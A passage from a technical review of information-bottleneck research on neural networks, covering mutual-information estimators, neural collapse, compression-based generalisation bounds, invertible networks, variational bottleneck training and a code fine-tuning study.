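Fixed bins also work poorly when activations have no upper limit. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev and colleagues found that the largest activation in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs, so when a layer's activations are small, they can all fall into the lowest bin. The researchers instead set the bin edges separately for each layer and epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. They also tried a second method, adding noise in proportion to the layer's largest activation.

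The study used the 12-digit task and a network much like the one from 2017. The two methods gave similar results, including compression in some ReLU networks that had not appeared with fixed bins. The study also tested L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. This made ReLU networks compress strongly late in training and drew all the layers toward one point on the information plane. Among the ReLU networks, accuracy correlated with compression only in the last layer, which turns sums into probabilities.

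Adaptive bins improve on fixed bins by removing the effect of scale, since multiplying every activation by ten does not change the true mutual information. But they can hide clustering. For a layer with one tanh unit, equal-count bins produce the same estimate, log₂ of the number of bins, at every weight until saturation makes the computer round different outputs to the same number. The rise and fall that fixed bins produced for such a unit would vanish. In larger layers, the estimate depends on how the units' activations coincide, and it is hard to say what noise or precision in the network the estimate corresponds to. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their methods rigorously.

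### Networks with 256 activation levels

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen avoided estimation in *Information Bottleneck* by training networks that round each activation to one of 256 values (8 bits) before passing it on. The values are evenly spaced between the layer's smallest and largest activations in that epoch. Each layer then has a finite number of states, so I(X;T) can be computed exactly by counting how many inputs share each state. The researchers concede that this only moves the rounding to a different place, but the move matters because the network now has to do its task with the rounded values.

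On the 12-digit task, 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks, each trained for 8,000 epochs, did about as well as networks without rounding. The output layer fitted and then compressed in both kinds. In the tanh networks, the last hidden layer also had a compression phase, while the earlier ones stayed nearly constant. No hidden layer in the ReLU networks had one. The calculation involved no estimation error, so a poor estimator cannot explain these results.

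For MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues used ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and finally 2 units. These networks had small compression phases around epoch 1,500, but their accuracy reached only about 90%. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, and all their layers except the last stayed at the maximum throughout. The narrow networks compress because two units with 256 levels each have 65,536 joint states, fewer than the 70,000 images in MNIST, so some images must share a state. Sixteen units have 2¹²⁸ joint states, far more than the number of images. Exact calculation is therefore possible for wide networks but shows almost no compression.

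They also varied the precision. At 32 bits, the usual setting, the layers lost almost no information. At 4 bits, the information planes looked like the binned plots from earlier studies, but the networks fitted the data less well. This suggests that coarse bins discard details that an ordinary network uses.

### Compressing the data before measuring

The remaining option for wide layers is to reduce their activations to fewer numbers before estimating mutual information. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues did this in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023). They trained an autoencoder (a network that squeezes data into a few numbers and reconstructs it) to describe each MNIST image by four numbers. They also reduced each layer's activations to four numbers, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance.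 They added a little random noise after each layer to keep the mutual information finite, then estimated the information between the two short descriptions from the distances between neighbouring points.

Replacing data with a shorter description leaves mutual information unchanged if the data can be recovered exactly from that description. Exact recovery is plausible for data with only a few degrees of freedom, and the method recovered known values well on artificial images of rectangles and blobs. There is no guarantee for other data. Butakov and colleagues proved that the best linear compression, judged by reconstruction error, can destroy any amount of mutual information. For example, suppose one unit outputs 10 for red and −10 for blue, and another outputs 0.1 for a circle and −0.1 for a square. Principal component analysis with one component keeps colour and discards shape, so if the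 label is the shape, the estimated information about it falls from 1 bit to 0.

Butakov and colleagues' MNIST classifier had three convolutional and two fully connected layers with leaky ReLU units. Several short episodes of fitting and compression seemed to alternate, with no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of episodes varied from layer to layer. The first switch to compression coincided with a faster drop in the loss, which is the opposite of the 2017 account, where compression began after most of the fitting was over. But earlier work had estimated that MNIST images have about 12 or 13 degrees of freedom, so a four-number description probably omits much of the network's input. Butakov and colleagues also ask for more evidence on the link with the loss.

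### Clusters and neural collapse

These disagreements are easier to understand if the measurements respond to geometric compression, in which activations move closer together in space. Geiger compared 20 lines of work on the information plane. Six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. He concluded that the reported compression is often consistent with activations shrinking or clustering, even where a real loss of information can be ruled out. Goldfeld and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from their work on noisy networks.

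Clustering by class is well documented in networks trained for a long time. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks that continue training after they stop making errors on their training data. In these networks they observed neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations for examples of the same class move toward their average until the variation within the class is negligible. The class averages also become evenly spaced, so that the averages of three classes, for example, end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

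If the collapse were complete, each class would have a single activation pattern, and T would contain nothing about the input beyond its class. Short of that, the mutual information in a deterministic network stays where it was, however small the clusters are. With added noise, it falls gradually. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, proved that

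I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / 2σ².

The left side is the superfluous information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). V is the average squared distance between an activation pattern and its class average, after rescaling the layer so that its longest pattern has length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on that scale. The bound follows from comparing the noise cloud around each pattern with a single cloud around the class average. When these clouds are closer together, it is harder to tell which input produced the noisy activation.

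With σ = 0.1, a V of 0.02 limits the superfluous information to 1.44 bits, and a V of 0.002 limits it to 0.14. Lowering σ to 0.01 raises the limit for V = 0.002 to 14.4 bits. Telling 10,000 photographs apart takes only 13.3 bits, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

Sakamoto and Sato also offer an explanation for late compression. They show that collapse can happen long after the network fits the training data, depending on the strength of weight decay, which is closely related to L2 regularisation. This explanation requires no random diffusion, and it fits the late compression that Chelombiev and colleagues found when they penalised large weights. However, the bound concerns the whole distribution of inputs, whereas researchers observe collapse on the training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an 18-layer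 network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did not collapse in the same way on test images.

### Tight clusters with more information

If compression in the information plane were the same thing as clustering, networks with tighter clusters should retain less information about their inputs. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* on about 500 trained networks, including convolutional networks and a small transformer. They used four image datasets and one dataset of news articles. They measured clustering by dividing the variance within classes by the squared distance between class averages, so a low ratio means tight, well-separated clusters.

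Half of their eight set-ups used the conditional entropy bottleneck, a training method that directly penalises superfluous information. The network learns how much Gaussian noise to add for each input, and a multiplier β weights correct classification against the penalty. The training objective provides an upper bound on the information. The other four set-ups used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random number close to 1. Adilova and colleagues proved that this makes the mutual information finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, extending an earlier result for ReLU. They estimated it by training one model to predict the distribution of T and another to predict T from X, then subtracting the second model's entropy from the first's. Within each set-up, they kept the dropout noise fixed and varied the clustering by adding a loss term that rewarded or penalised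 tight clusters.

Tighter clusters tended to go with more information. The rank correlation between information and the clustering ratio was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data for the conditional entropy bottleneck, and −0.46 on training data for dropout. In the bottleneck networks, a higher β improved accuracy, tightened the clusters and increased information. In the dropout networks, neither measure was closely related to accuracy.

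A small simulation in the same study shows how this can happen. Input information can be low because the clusters are tight or because the noise is strong, but only tight clusters give a low ratio. In the bottleneck networks, a low β makes the noise strong, which reduces the information and also scatters the activations used to calculate the ratio. Part of the negative correlation therefore results from the design, and the correlation does not contradict Goldfeld and colleagues, who followed single networks at a fixed noise level.

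The dropout networks are a better test because their noise setting did not change, and the relationship was unstable in them. Adilova and colleagues describe three sets of these networks as underfitting, normal and overfitting, with correlations of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 respectively. They suggest that generalisation may influence both quantities and so create the correlation, but leave a causal test to future work. The dropout estimates also need caution. They are several orders of magnitude above the logarithm of the number of classes, although 16 bits are enough to tell 50,000 images apart, so they depend heavily on the fitted models of T. The study does establish that information and clustering do not always change together in trained networks, so measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

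### Is a chosen resolution good enough?

One defence of noise-dependent measurements is that assuming infinite precision is unrealistic. Every computer rounds its numbers, and engineers often reduce precision further to run networks on phones. Lorenzen and colleagues argue that such rounding violates no assumption of the bottleneck theory and keeps its quantities from being trivial. The MNIST error counts of Goldfeld and colleagues also support this defence, because if noise of 0.05 leaves performance unchanged, the network was not relying on finer differences.

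This is a good reason to study mutual information at finite resolution, but it is not enough to support the claim that networks go through a compression phase. Networks ordinarily use 32-bit precision, which loses almost no information, and even 8-bit precision loses almost none in wide layers. To see compression there, the experimenter has to choose a coarser resolution. That choice is easiest to defend when the network trains with the noise or rounding in place, because the result then describes that network.

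The descriptive claim, that trained networks come close to solving the bottleneck problem, also requires more evidence than a fall in input information. A layer's distance from the optimal curve depends on the value of I(X;T), which in turn depends on the resolution. When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins, their layers fell on or near the curve. At the exact value of 12 bits, each of those layers would carry at least 11 bits that a yes-or-no label cannot account for, and so would the layers of an untrained network. The original claim therefore fails for deterministic tanh networks. A weaker claim, that training makes inputs of the same class harder to tell apart at a stated level of noise, still holds for some networks.

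How much that weaker claim tells us about a representation depends on whether later layers can use very small differences in it. With noise of 0.01, the unit that computes s + 0.001c has practically lost colour, and no later layer could use it. Without the noise, a later layer could recover colour perfectly by subtracting the shape and multiplying the remainder by 1,000. Ordinary networks are trained without such noise, so their training conditions do not determine which description is right.

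## Whether less input information means better generalisation

The claim that networks generalise because they compress raises three questions. The first is whether compression is sufficient, so that every network with low input information has a small generalisation gap. The second is whether it is necessary, so that no network with high input information has a small gap. The third is whether the networks people train in practice do well on new data because their layers lose information. Most of the theory consists of upper bounds, which limit the gap when input information is low. These bounds can help only with the first question, because when input information is high they allow a large gap but do not predict one.

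### Counting groups of inputs

The best-known bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose a hidden layer sorts the inputs into groups, and the later layers answer yes or no for each group. If the layer keeps I(X;T) bits about the input, there are in effect 2^I(X;T) groups. With 5 bits there are 32 groups and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to label them. In learning theory, the gap for a rule chosen from a fixed list depends on the logarithm of the list's length, so the 4.3 billion labellings contribute only about 32 to the bound:

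gap² ≤ (2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n.

Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound fails. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, trace the idea to a 2018 talk by Tishby. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, give it in the form above and call it a conjecture because its proof was incomplete. For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it gives these limits:

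| Input information | Effective number of groups | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.02 |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 0.18 |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 0.74 |

A network that makes no errors on its training data would therefore make at most about 2% errors on new data if it kept 5 bits, but could make up to 74% if it kept 16. Just below 17 bits the limit passes 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun give the same threshold, log 2n, below which they say the error depends exponentially on input information.

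The slogan that one bit of compression is worth doubling the data comes from this bound. Removing a bit halves 2^I(X;T), which has almost the same effect as doubling n. Going from 12 bits to 11 lowers the bound from 0.18 to 0.13, and so does going from 60,000 examples to 120,000. By this reasoning, removing ten bits would have about the same effect as a thousand times more data.

The calculation assumes that the groups are about equally likely and that nobody used the training data to choose them. It also requires I(X;T) to be finite, but I(X;T) is usually infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs.

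Earlier results by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, which Tishby and Zaslavsky relied on in 2015, do allow for groups learned from the data. They concern how accurately a sample estimates label information, and Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show how much data they require. Ignoring logarithms of n, an estimate within ε of the true value needs more than C² · log(1/δ) · I(X;T)/ε² examples, where C is greater than 1 divided by the probability of the rarest input. In the 2017 experiment with 4,096 equally likely inputs, C is more than 4,096. Estimating the label information of a 1-bit representation to within 0.1 would then take about 5 billion examples. By that point the network would have seen all 4,096 inputs many times and would have no new ones to generalise to.

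### Rare groups and memorised labels

The counting argument assumes that groups are equally likely, and it can fail when they are not. Suppose 90% of inputs fall into one group and the other 10% are spread evenly over about a million (2²⁰) small groups, each with its own yes-or-no label. The entropy is only 2.5 bits, so the calculation uses fewer than six groups instead of a million. By this calculation, about 7,400 examples would guarantee a gap below 2.5%. But 7,400 examples would cover fewer than one in a thousand of the rare groups. The network would have to guess the labels of the others, giving an error rate of 5% on new data even if it made no errors in training. Reducing that to 2.5% would require covering half the rare groups, which takes about 7 million examples.

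Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved a correct version of the bound for representations fixed in advance. The number of examples needed still grows exponentially with entropy, but the exponent also contains 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable gap. They showed that this factor cannot be removed, because with 2 bits of entropy and ε = 0.01, some distributions require 2¹⁰⁰ examples. Compression therefore helps in this setting, but far less reliably than the slogan suggests.

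Their second result is more damaging for neural networks, because a network learns its representation from the same data used to measure its fit. An encoder trained on 60,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, could be a lookup table that outputs 0 for every training cat, 1 for every training dog, and an arbitrary 0 or 1 for any other photograph. Its output carries 1 bit about the input and perfectly predicts the training labels. The counting bound limits the gap between training and test error to 0.7%, but the actual gap is 50% because the table does no better than chance on new photographs.

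Low input information is therefore not sufficient for generalisation when the encoder is learned. The lookup table does all its memorising in the encoder, but I(X;T) measures only how many bits of information T carries about the input. Any sound bound has to account for how the encoder was chosen.

### A charge for learning the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that makes this charge. They began with a fixed encoder, for which the gap shrinks roughly as

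√((I(X;T|Y) + 1)/n).

This formula improves on the counting argument because it uses information directly rather than as an exponent, and includes only the superfluous part, I(X;T|Y), which can fall to zero without any loss of label information. It leaves out factors that grow at most logarithmically with n, so it cannot give a percentage for 60,000 examples. Those factors must also depend on the data, since Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues' hard distributions rule out a single constant for every case.

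A fixed encoder is a realistic assumption in transfer learning, where engineers take layers trained on one large dataset and train only the last few on another. In ordinary training, the encoder depends on the training set, and the bound becomes roughly

√((I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S))/n).

Here φ is the encoder, S is the training set, and I(φ;S) is the information the trained encoder carries about the particular examples in S. For the lookup table, this is about 60,000 bits, one for each photograph. Dividing by the 60,000 examples gives about 1, so the bound no longer guarantees a small gap.

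The theorem gives a limit for every layer and uses the lowest. Deeper layers tend to have less superfluous information, but the encoder leading to them includes more weights and can carry more information about the training set. The lowest limit may therefore come from a layer somewhere in the middle.

A further difficulty is that in deterministic networks, I(X;T|Y) stays the same throughout training in any layer that keeps all inputs distinct. Kawaguchi and colleagues address this by rounding the activations and adding to the bound a penalty of twice the largest change in loss that the rounding can cause. Coarser rounding lowers the information but tends to raise the penalty, so it doesn't automatically improve the bound.

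For the unit that computes shape plus a trace of colour (s + 0.001c), rounding the output to whole numbers removes colour and reduces the superfluous information from 1 bit to 0. If the later layers use only the sign of the output, rounding hardly affects the loss and the penalty is small. If they magnify the tiny difference to recover colour and use it, rounding can change the answer and the penalty may be large. So a measurement of compression at a chosen resolution is evidence about generalisation only when combined with a measurement of how much the rest of the network relies on finer detail.

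### Describing all the representations together

In *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) argue that I(X;T) is the wrong quantity to start from. They cite evidence that the generalisation gap follows geometric compression more closely than it follows I(X;T). They also object that mutual information ignores how a representation is arranged. Suppose a layer has ten possible values. If circles produce the values 1 to 5 and squares produce 6 to 10, a single threshold separates them. If circles produce the odd values and squares the even ones, separating them takes nine thresholds. I(X;T) can be the same in both cases, although the second arrangement leaves much more for the later layers to learn.

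They also consider the existing bounds too weak. A 2018 bound by Vera and colleagues contains a term proportional to the number of possible representations divided by the square root of the number of examples. For two units with 256 levels each and 60,000 examples, that ratio is about 268, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. They say that Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound has similar shortcomings.

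Their alternative uses description length, the number of bits or nats needed to write something down. They mix the n training examples with n new ones and ask how briefly a code can describe the representations of all 2n together. The code must be fixed in advance and treat training and new examples alike. If an encoder handles its training examples differently from new ones, such a code has to spend extra bits on the difference. With K classes, the average gap is then at most

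2√((2 · description length + K + 2)/n).

The photographs of cats and dogs show how this differs from input information. Suppose an encoder outputs 1 for every photograph above some brightness and 0 for the rest. If half the photographs are brighter than that, the output has 1 bit of input information, the same as the lookup table. Someone who has all 120,000 photographs can sort them by brightness, which leaves only 120,001 possible places to put the cut-off. Specifying one takes 11.7 nats, so the bound on the gap is 0.04. The lookup table's outputs follow no such rule and take tens of thousands of bits to describe, so its bound is above 1.

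The brightness encoder will perform about equally well on old and new photographs, but it may be useless for telling cats from dogs. Generalisation in this sense is not enough, because people also want a network to be accurate. The bound is also informative only when the descriptions are very short. With ten classes and 60,000 training examples, it becomes vacuous at a total of about 7,500 nats, or 0.06 nats for each of the 120,000 representations.

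Sefidgaran and colleagues also allow approximate descriptions, as long as the approximation has little effect on the predictions. Tight clusters then make the descriptions shorter, because the code can replace each activation pattern with the centre of its cluster. This approximation brings geometric compression into the theory and keeps the bound meaningful for deterministic networks, where I(X;T) may be infinite. The result supports the general idea that simplicity helps generalisation, but it concerns the simplicity of the encoder's behaviour across many examples, which the bottleneck objective does not measure.

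### Short descriptions of the weights

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask this question directly but define compression differently. They consider a network compressed if its trained weights have a short description. They estimate the length of that description from prequential regret, which depends on how quickly the network learns to predict labels it has not yet seen.

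The calculation uses a hypothetical sender who transmits the training labels in blocks to a receiver who already has the images and knows the starting weights and training procedure. Both train a network on the blocks sent so far and use its predictions to encode and decode the next one, so a label takes few bits if the network gave it a high probability. The receiver can repeat the whole training run, so the sender never needs to send the finished weights. The regret is the total number of bits sent minus the number the same labels would take if encoded with the finished network.

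For example, suppose there are 1,000 labels from ten classes. The first 100 take log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, each to encode because no training has happened yet. If the network trained on those 100 predicts the other 900 well enough to encode them in an average of 1 bit each, the total is 1,232 bits. The finished network might encode all 1,000 at 0.05 bits each, or 50 bits, so the regret is 1,182 bits. If the labels were random, every new block would still take 3.3 bits per label, and a network that eventually memorised them would have a regret of about 3,300 bits.

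Yang and colleagues proved that, on average, the regret is at least as large as a certain description length of the weights, which depends on how likely training is to produce those weights when the labels vary. The result holds only if the network fits its training labels well and its weights do not nearly identify those labels. This condition can fail when the network memorises strongly, which is when a warning about poor generalisation would be most useful, and it cannot be checked directly for a real network.

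This connects to the bottleneck through I(φ;S), the extra term in the bound for learned encoders. An encoder cannot carry more information about the training set than it takes to describe its weights, so a short description keeps that term small, but it does not limit I(X;T|Y). The answer to the question in the paper's title is therefore a conditional yes for compressed weights. Whether a layer that discards input information generalises better remains open.

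Even where the answer is yes, the support comes more from experiments than from the bound. For deterministic training, Yang and colleagues derive a limit on the number of test errors, but the limit includes the information needed to specify which examples were used for training. Four examples can be divided into two for training and two for testing in six ways. Suppose a network gets both training examples right and both test examples wrong. A random division would put both errors in the test set one time in six. The theorem rules out only outcomes with a probability below one sixth multiplied by further factors smaller than 1, so it permits this one. The same calculation works for any number of examples, however small the regret, so the bound never excludes a network that fits all its training data and fails on every test example.

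### Networks that keep the whole image

Whether compression is necessary is easier to settle, because one network that generalises well without compressing its input would show that it is not. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) used ImageNet to train networks whose hidden layers retain enough information to recover the original image exactly.

Each block of such a network splits its activations into two halves, a and b. It rearranges b but otherwise leaves it unchanged, and replaces a with a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. F can lose information without the block losing any, because b is still available and a can be recovered by calculating F(b) and subtracting it. If a = 3, b = 5 and F(b) = b², the block outputs 5 and 28. The square alone would not show whether b was 5 or −5, but the output includes b, so subtracting 25 from 28 recovers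 a. These networks also shrink the picture by moving pixels into additional channels, whereas most image networks discard pixels.

| Network | Error on ImageNet | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 24.7% | 26 million |
| Invertible network with widened layers | 24.7% | 181 million |
| Invertible network with layers the size of the image | 26.7% | 29 million |

The wide version matched the ordinary network but had about seven times as many weights. The smaller one did slightly worse, though Jacobsen and colleagues think further tuning could probably narrow the difference. When they ran the smaller network backwards on the ImageNet validation images, the average relative error was 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the limit of the computer's precision.

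The networks do discard information at the end, where they average the last layer over positions in the image and turn the result into scores for 1,000 classes. But any classifier has to reduce an image to a class, so defending the bottleneck by pointing to this step gives up the interesting part of the claim, which is that hidden layers compress the input. Tishby and Zaslavsky had argued that they must do so to keep the error on new data tolerable. In these networks, the hidden layers keep all the information in the input.

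The results fit geometric compression better. Jacobsen and colleagues found that simple classifiers reading the activations became more accurate with depth, including one that just copies the label of the nearest training example. Images of the same class were evidently moving closer together. At the last layer, the researchers could discard all but the 200 or so directions with the most variance before accuracy fell noticeably. Changing the input in most directions also had very little effect on the output. For a typical image with about 150,000 numbers, 10,000 directions accounted for 97% of the network's local response, measured by squared strength. A little noise in the last layer could therefore hide much of the image, even though the exact activations preserve all of it. The experiment shows that networks can generalise well without losing information, but leaves open whether they need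 to make irrelevant differences small.

Irreversible layers may still help in some networks. In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) derives upper bounds on the error that depend on three factors, one of which is the information lost through irreversible operations. This is consistent with the results on invertible networks, because an upper bound can be lower when more information is lost without implying that every network needs to lose information. Kawaguchi and colleagues similarly describe their own theorem as "one way to control generalization errors" but not a necessary one.

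### Correlation across trained networks

In ordinary training, the evidence so far that less input information causes better generalisation is mostly correlational. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on samples of 15,000 images from CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture, weight decay, batch size, training sample and random seed, and estimated the information in each layer by adding noise after training. Yang and colleagues later trained 540 networks with matching settings and calculated the regret. The table gives each measure's linear correlation with the generalisation gap, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation.

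| Measure | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input information, average over layers | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Input information, lowest layer | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Superfluous plus encoder information, lowest layer | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The sum of the two terms predicts the gap better than either kind of information alone, as the theorem would suggest. Its advantage depends on how one measures agreement, though. If we only compare the order in which the measures rank the networks, average input information reaches 0.85 for the gap in loss, and the sum reaches 0.86. (Yang and colleagues' own comparison omits this best version of the sum, but the regret comes out ahead of it anyway.)

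The regret's high correlation with the final generalisation gap is to be expected. Each block of labels is new to the network that predicts it, so the loss on that block measures error on new data. Subtracting the finished network's loss on its training data gives something much like a generalisation gap, averaged over training sets of increasing size. The correlation makes the regret a useful predictor that needs no separate test set, but it is weak evidence that networks generalise because their weights have short descriptions.

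The correlations with input information have a different weakness. Stronger weight decay can reduce overfitting, and it can also draw activations together so that the added noise hides more of the input. Input information and the generalisation gap would then fall together even if neither affected the other. Adilova and colleagues found no close relation between information and accuracy in dropout networks with a fixed noise setting.

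In another experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small networks to sort points into five classes while holding one estimate of input information nearly constant, at about half its usual level. The networks still differed in how well they generalised. A second estimate, which was not held constant, had a correlation of 0.37 with the generalisation gap. The best predictor was the sum of superfluous and encoder information, with a correlation of 0.41, but this accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the gap between networks.

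## Using the bottleneck to explain why two networks generalise differently

### What the explanation has to show

Suppose two networks label all their training photographs correctly, but one mislabels 5% of new photographs and the other 15%. Because their training scores are equal, we can't explain the difference by saying that one of them fitted the data better. To explain it by compression, we would need to show that the better network's layers keep less input information, using a measurement that doesn't already include errors on new data. (Prequential regret, for example, does include them.)

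That would establish only a correlation. We would also need an experiment that changes compression alone, which is difficult because ordinary networks have no setting for it. Using weight decay to change compression, for example, also limits the size of the weights, which may improve generalisation for another reason. Compression also has to explain the difference better than rival explanations do. If networks with equally small weights generalise equally well however much they compress, the size of the weights explains the difference and compression adds nothing to that explanation.

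*Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (Räz, 2022) describes what kind of explanation the bottleneck could provide. It starts from a model of explanation by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. To explain why something has a property, we divide things of its kind into groups with different probabilities of having that property, and stop when no further division would change the probabilities. Half of the four pictures are circles, so the probability of the label "circle" starts at one half. Dividing the pictures by shape changes it to 1 in one group and 0 in the other. Dividing them again by colour doesn't change these probabilities, so the explanation should mention shape and leave out colour. Räz proved that a minimal sufficient summary forms the same groups that Salmon's model requires. The bottleneck is a relaxed version of such a summary.

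This helps to explain why a picture has its label, but we want to know why one network generalises better than another. We can use Salmon's model to address that question if we divide up trained networks instead of pictures. We would group them by architecture, weight decay and so on, then check whether dividing each group further by compression changes the probability of a small generalisation gap. Räz calls such explanations subcausal. Even if we found a clear statistical pattern among networks, we would not know from it what happens when someone changes compression.

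### True labels and random labels

A large network can usually memorise randomly assigned labels, even though there is nothing to learn from them. A network trained on random labels can therefore match the training score of one trained on true labels. But the network trained on true labels does well on new photographs, while the other does no better than chance.

The amount of information a layer holds about its input does not distinguish these networks. A deterministic layer that keeps all 50,000 training photographs distinct holds 15.6 bits in either network. If both networks later group the photographs into ten tight clusters, one for each of ten equally common labels, a coarse measurement on the training data gives about 3.3 bits for both. In the network trained on random labels, each cluster would mix photographs of different things, such as cats and lorries.

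Achille and Soatto (2018), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, looked instead at how much information the weights hold about the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound adds a similar term for a learned encoder. To memorise 50,000 random labels from ten classes, the weights must store at least 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits, because anyone with the weights and the photographs can recover every label. With true labels, the weights need to store only enough to specify a rule that predicts them.

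Achille and Soatto proposed penalising the information that a network's weights store about the training data. With random labels, storing one more bit lowers the total training loss by at most one bit, so memorising helps only if the penalty per bit is below 1. They predicted that networks would switch abruptly from memorising the labels to failing to fit them as the penalty rose past that point, and observed this in image classifiers. With true labels, one bit about a general rule can improve the predictions for thousands of photographs, so it may be worth storing even under a much higher penalty.

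The comparison is good evidence that memorising requires information in the weights. It is much weaker evidence about why two ordinary networks differ, because the researchers randomised the labels, and no network can predict new random labels better than chance. Among the image classifiers that Kawaguchi and colleagues trained on true labels, information in the weights was only weakly correlated with the generalisation gap. Information in the weights can therefore distinguish learning from pure memorisation without explaining much of the smaller differences between networks that have all learned something.

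### Turning the bottleneck into a training objective

Researchers can change compression directly by adding a penalty to the training loss for the information a network keeps about its input. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual method, which replaces the two hard-to-compute mutual informations with quantities that a network can calculate on each batch of examples.

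For each input, the encoder gives every unit a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a fixed activation. The network then draws the activation as t = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. Because the randomness is all in ε, the optimiser can calculate how a change in μ or σ would affect the loss.

Input information is the average divergence between the distribution of T for one input and the distribution of T over all inputs. The second distribution is hard to calculate, so the method replaces it with a fixed one, r(t), usually a standard normal. This can only increase the average:

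I(X;T) ≤ average of D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)].

The right side exceeds the input information by the divergence between the true overall distribution of T and r(t). It is therefore an upper bound, and lowering it may reduce the information itself by a smaller amount.

For label information, the method trains a decoder that predicts Y from the sampled T. As in ordinary training, a low cross-entropy guarantees high label information, so the objective to minimise is

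cross-entropy of the decoder + λ · average of D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)],

where λ is the price of a bit of input information and corresponds to 1/β in the 1999 objective.

For one unit, the divergence from a standard normal is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. Suppose the network sorts the four pictures by shape, but one of its units encodes colour, with a mean of 1 for red, a mean of −1 for blue and a standard deviation of 0.5. The unit's divergence is 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. This is more than the 1 bit that colour holds because the divergence is only an upper bound on the information. If training moves both means to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, the unit outputs pure noise and its divergence falls to 0. The network's predictions do not get worse, because the decoder does not need colour to sort the pictures by shape.

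Besides compressing the representation, the penalty adds noise, limits how large the means can grow, and reduces the number of units that carry a signal. Each of these might improve generalisation by itself. Attributing better generalisation to compression therefore requires a comparison network with the same noise and no penalty, and preferably others with fewer units or well-tuned weight decay.

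### A penalty for fine-tuning on code

In *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of penalty to language models that write computer code. They fine-tuned trained models, which means training them further on a specialised dataset. They argue that the models had already memorised much of that dataset and that this limited what ordinary fine-tuning could achieve.

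The measure of memorisation is how well a model predicts the 20% of tokens (pieces of text) it finds hardest in each example. The original models did much better on the code than on biographies of invented authors, which the models could not have seen. However, code is more repetitive than biography, so some of this difference would appear without memorisation. Newly written code would have been a better reference.

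The penalty acts on the activations of an intermediate layer, such as the 20th. A small extra encoder turns them into a noisy representation T, and training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the bottleneck objective. The table gives results for DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 7 billion weights, on human-written problems in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The model was fine-tuned on about 222,000 examples.

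| Training | Single attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 34.6% | 44.2% | 24.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.6% | 57.8% | 27.6% |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 52.0% | 55.8% | 48.1% |

The model with the penalty did much better on single attempts, but it did not solve more problems when given ten tries. It mostly became more consistent. A model with an even chance on every attempt at every problem will succeed at least once in ten tries on 99.9% of problems, and all ten times on only 0.1%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same single-attempt score, but gets 50% on both of the other measures. The penalty may therefore have made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find, which is useful to a programmer but is different from learning a more general rule.

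Gains elsewhere were smaller. CodeLlama, another model, improved from 46.2% to 49.7% on single attempts at the same problems. Llama 3, fine-tuned on a different dataset and tested on Python, improved from 56.7% to 61.6%. After ordinary fine-tuning, CodeLlama reportedly solved 44.0% of problems at least once in ten attempts but 48.7% at least twice, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

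It is also unclear whether the penalty reduced the model's information about its input. Wang and colleagues write their bottleneck objective in the 1999 form and set β to 0.02 for Verilog. As with the four pictures, any β below 1 makes a constant T the best solution. The ordinary loss, as they write it, does not depend on the additional encoder, so that encoder could minimise the penalty by outputting pure noise while the 20th layer kept all its information about the input.

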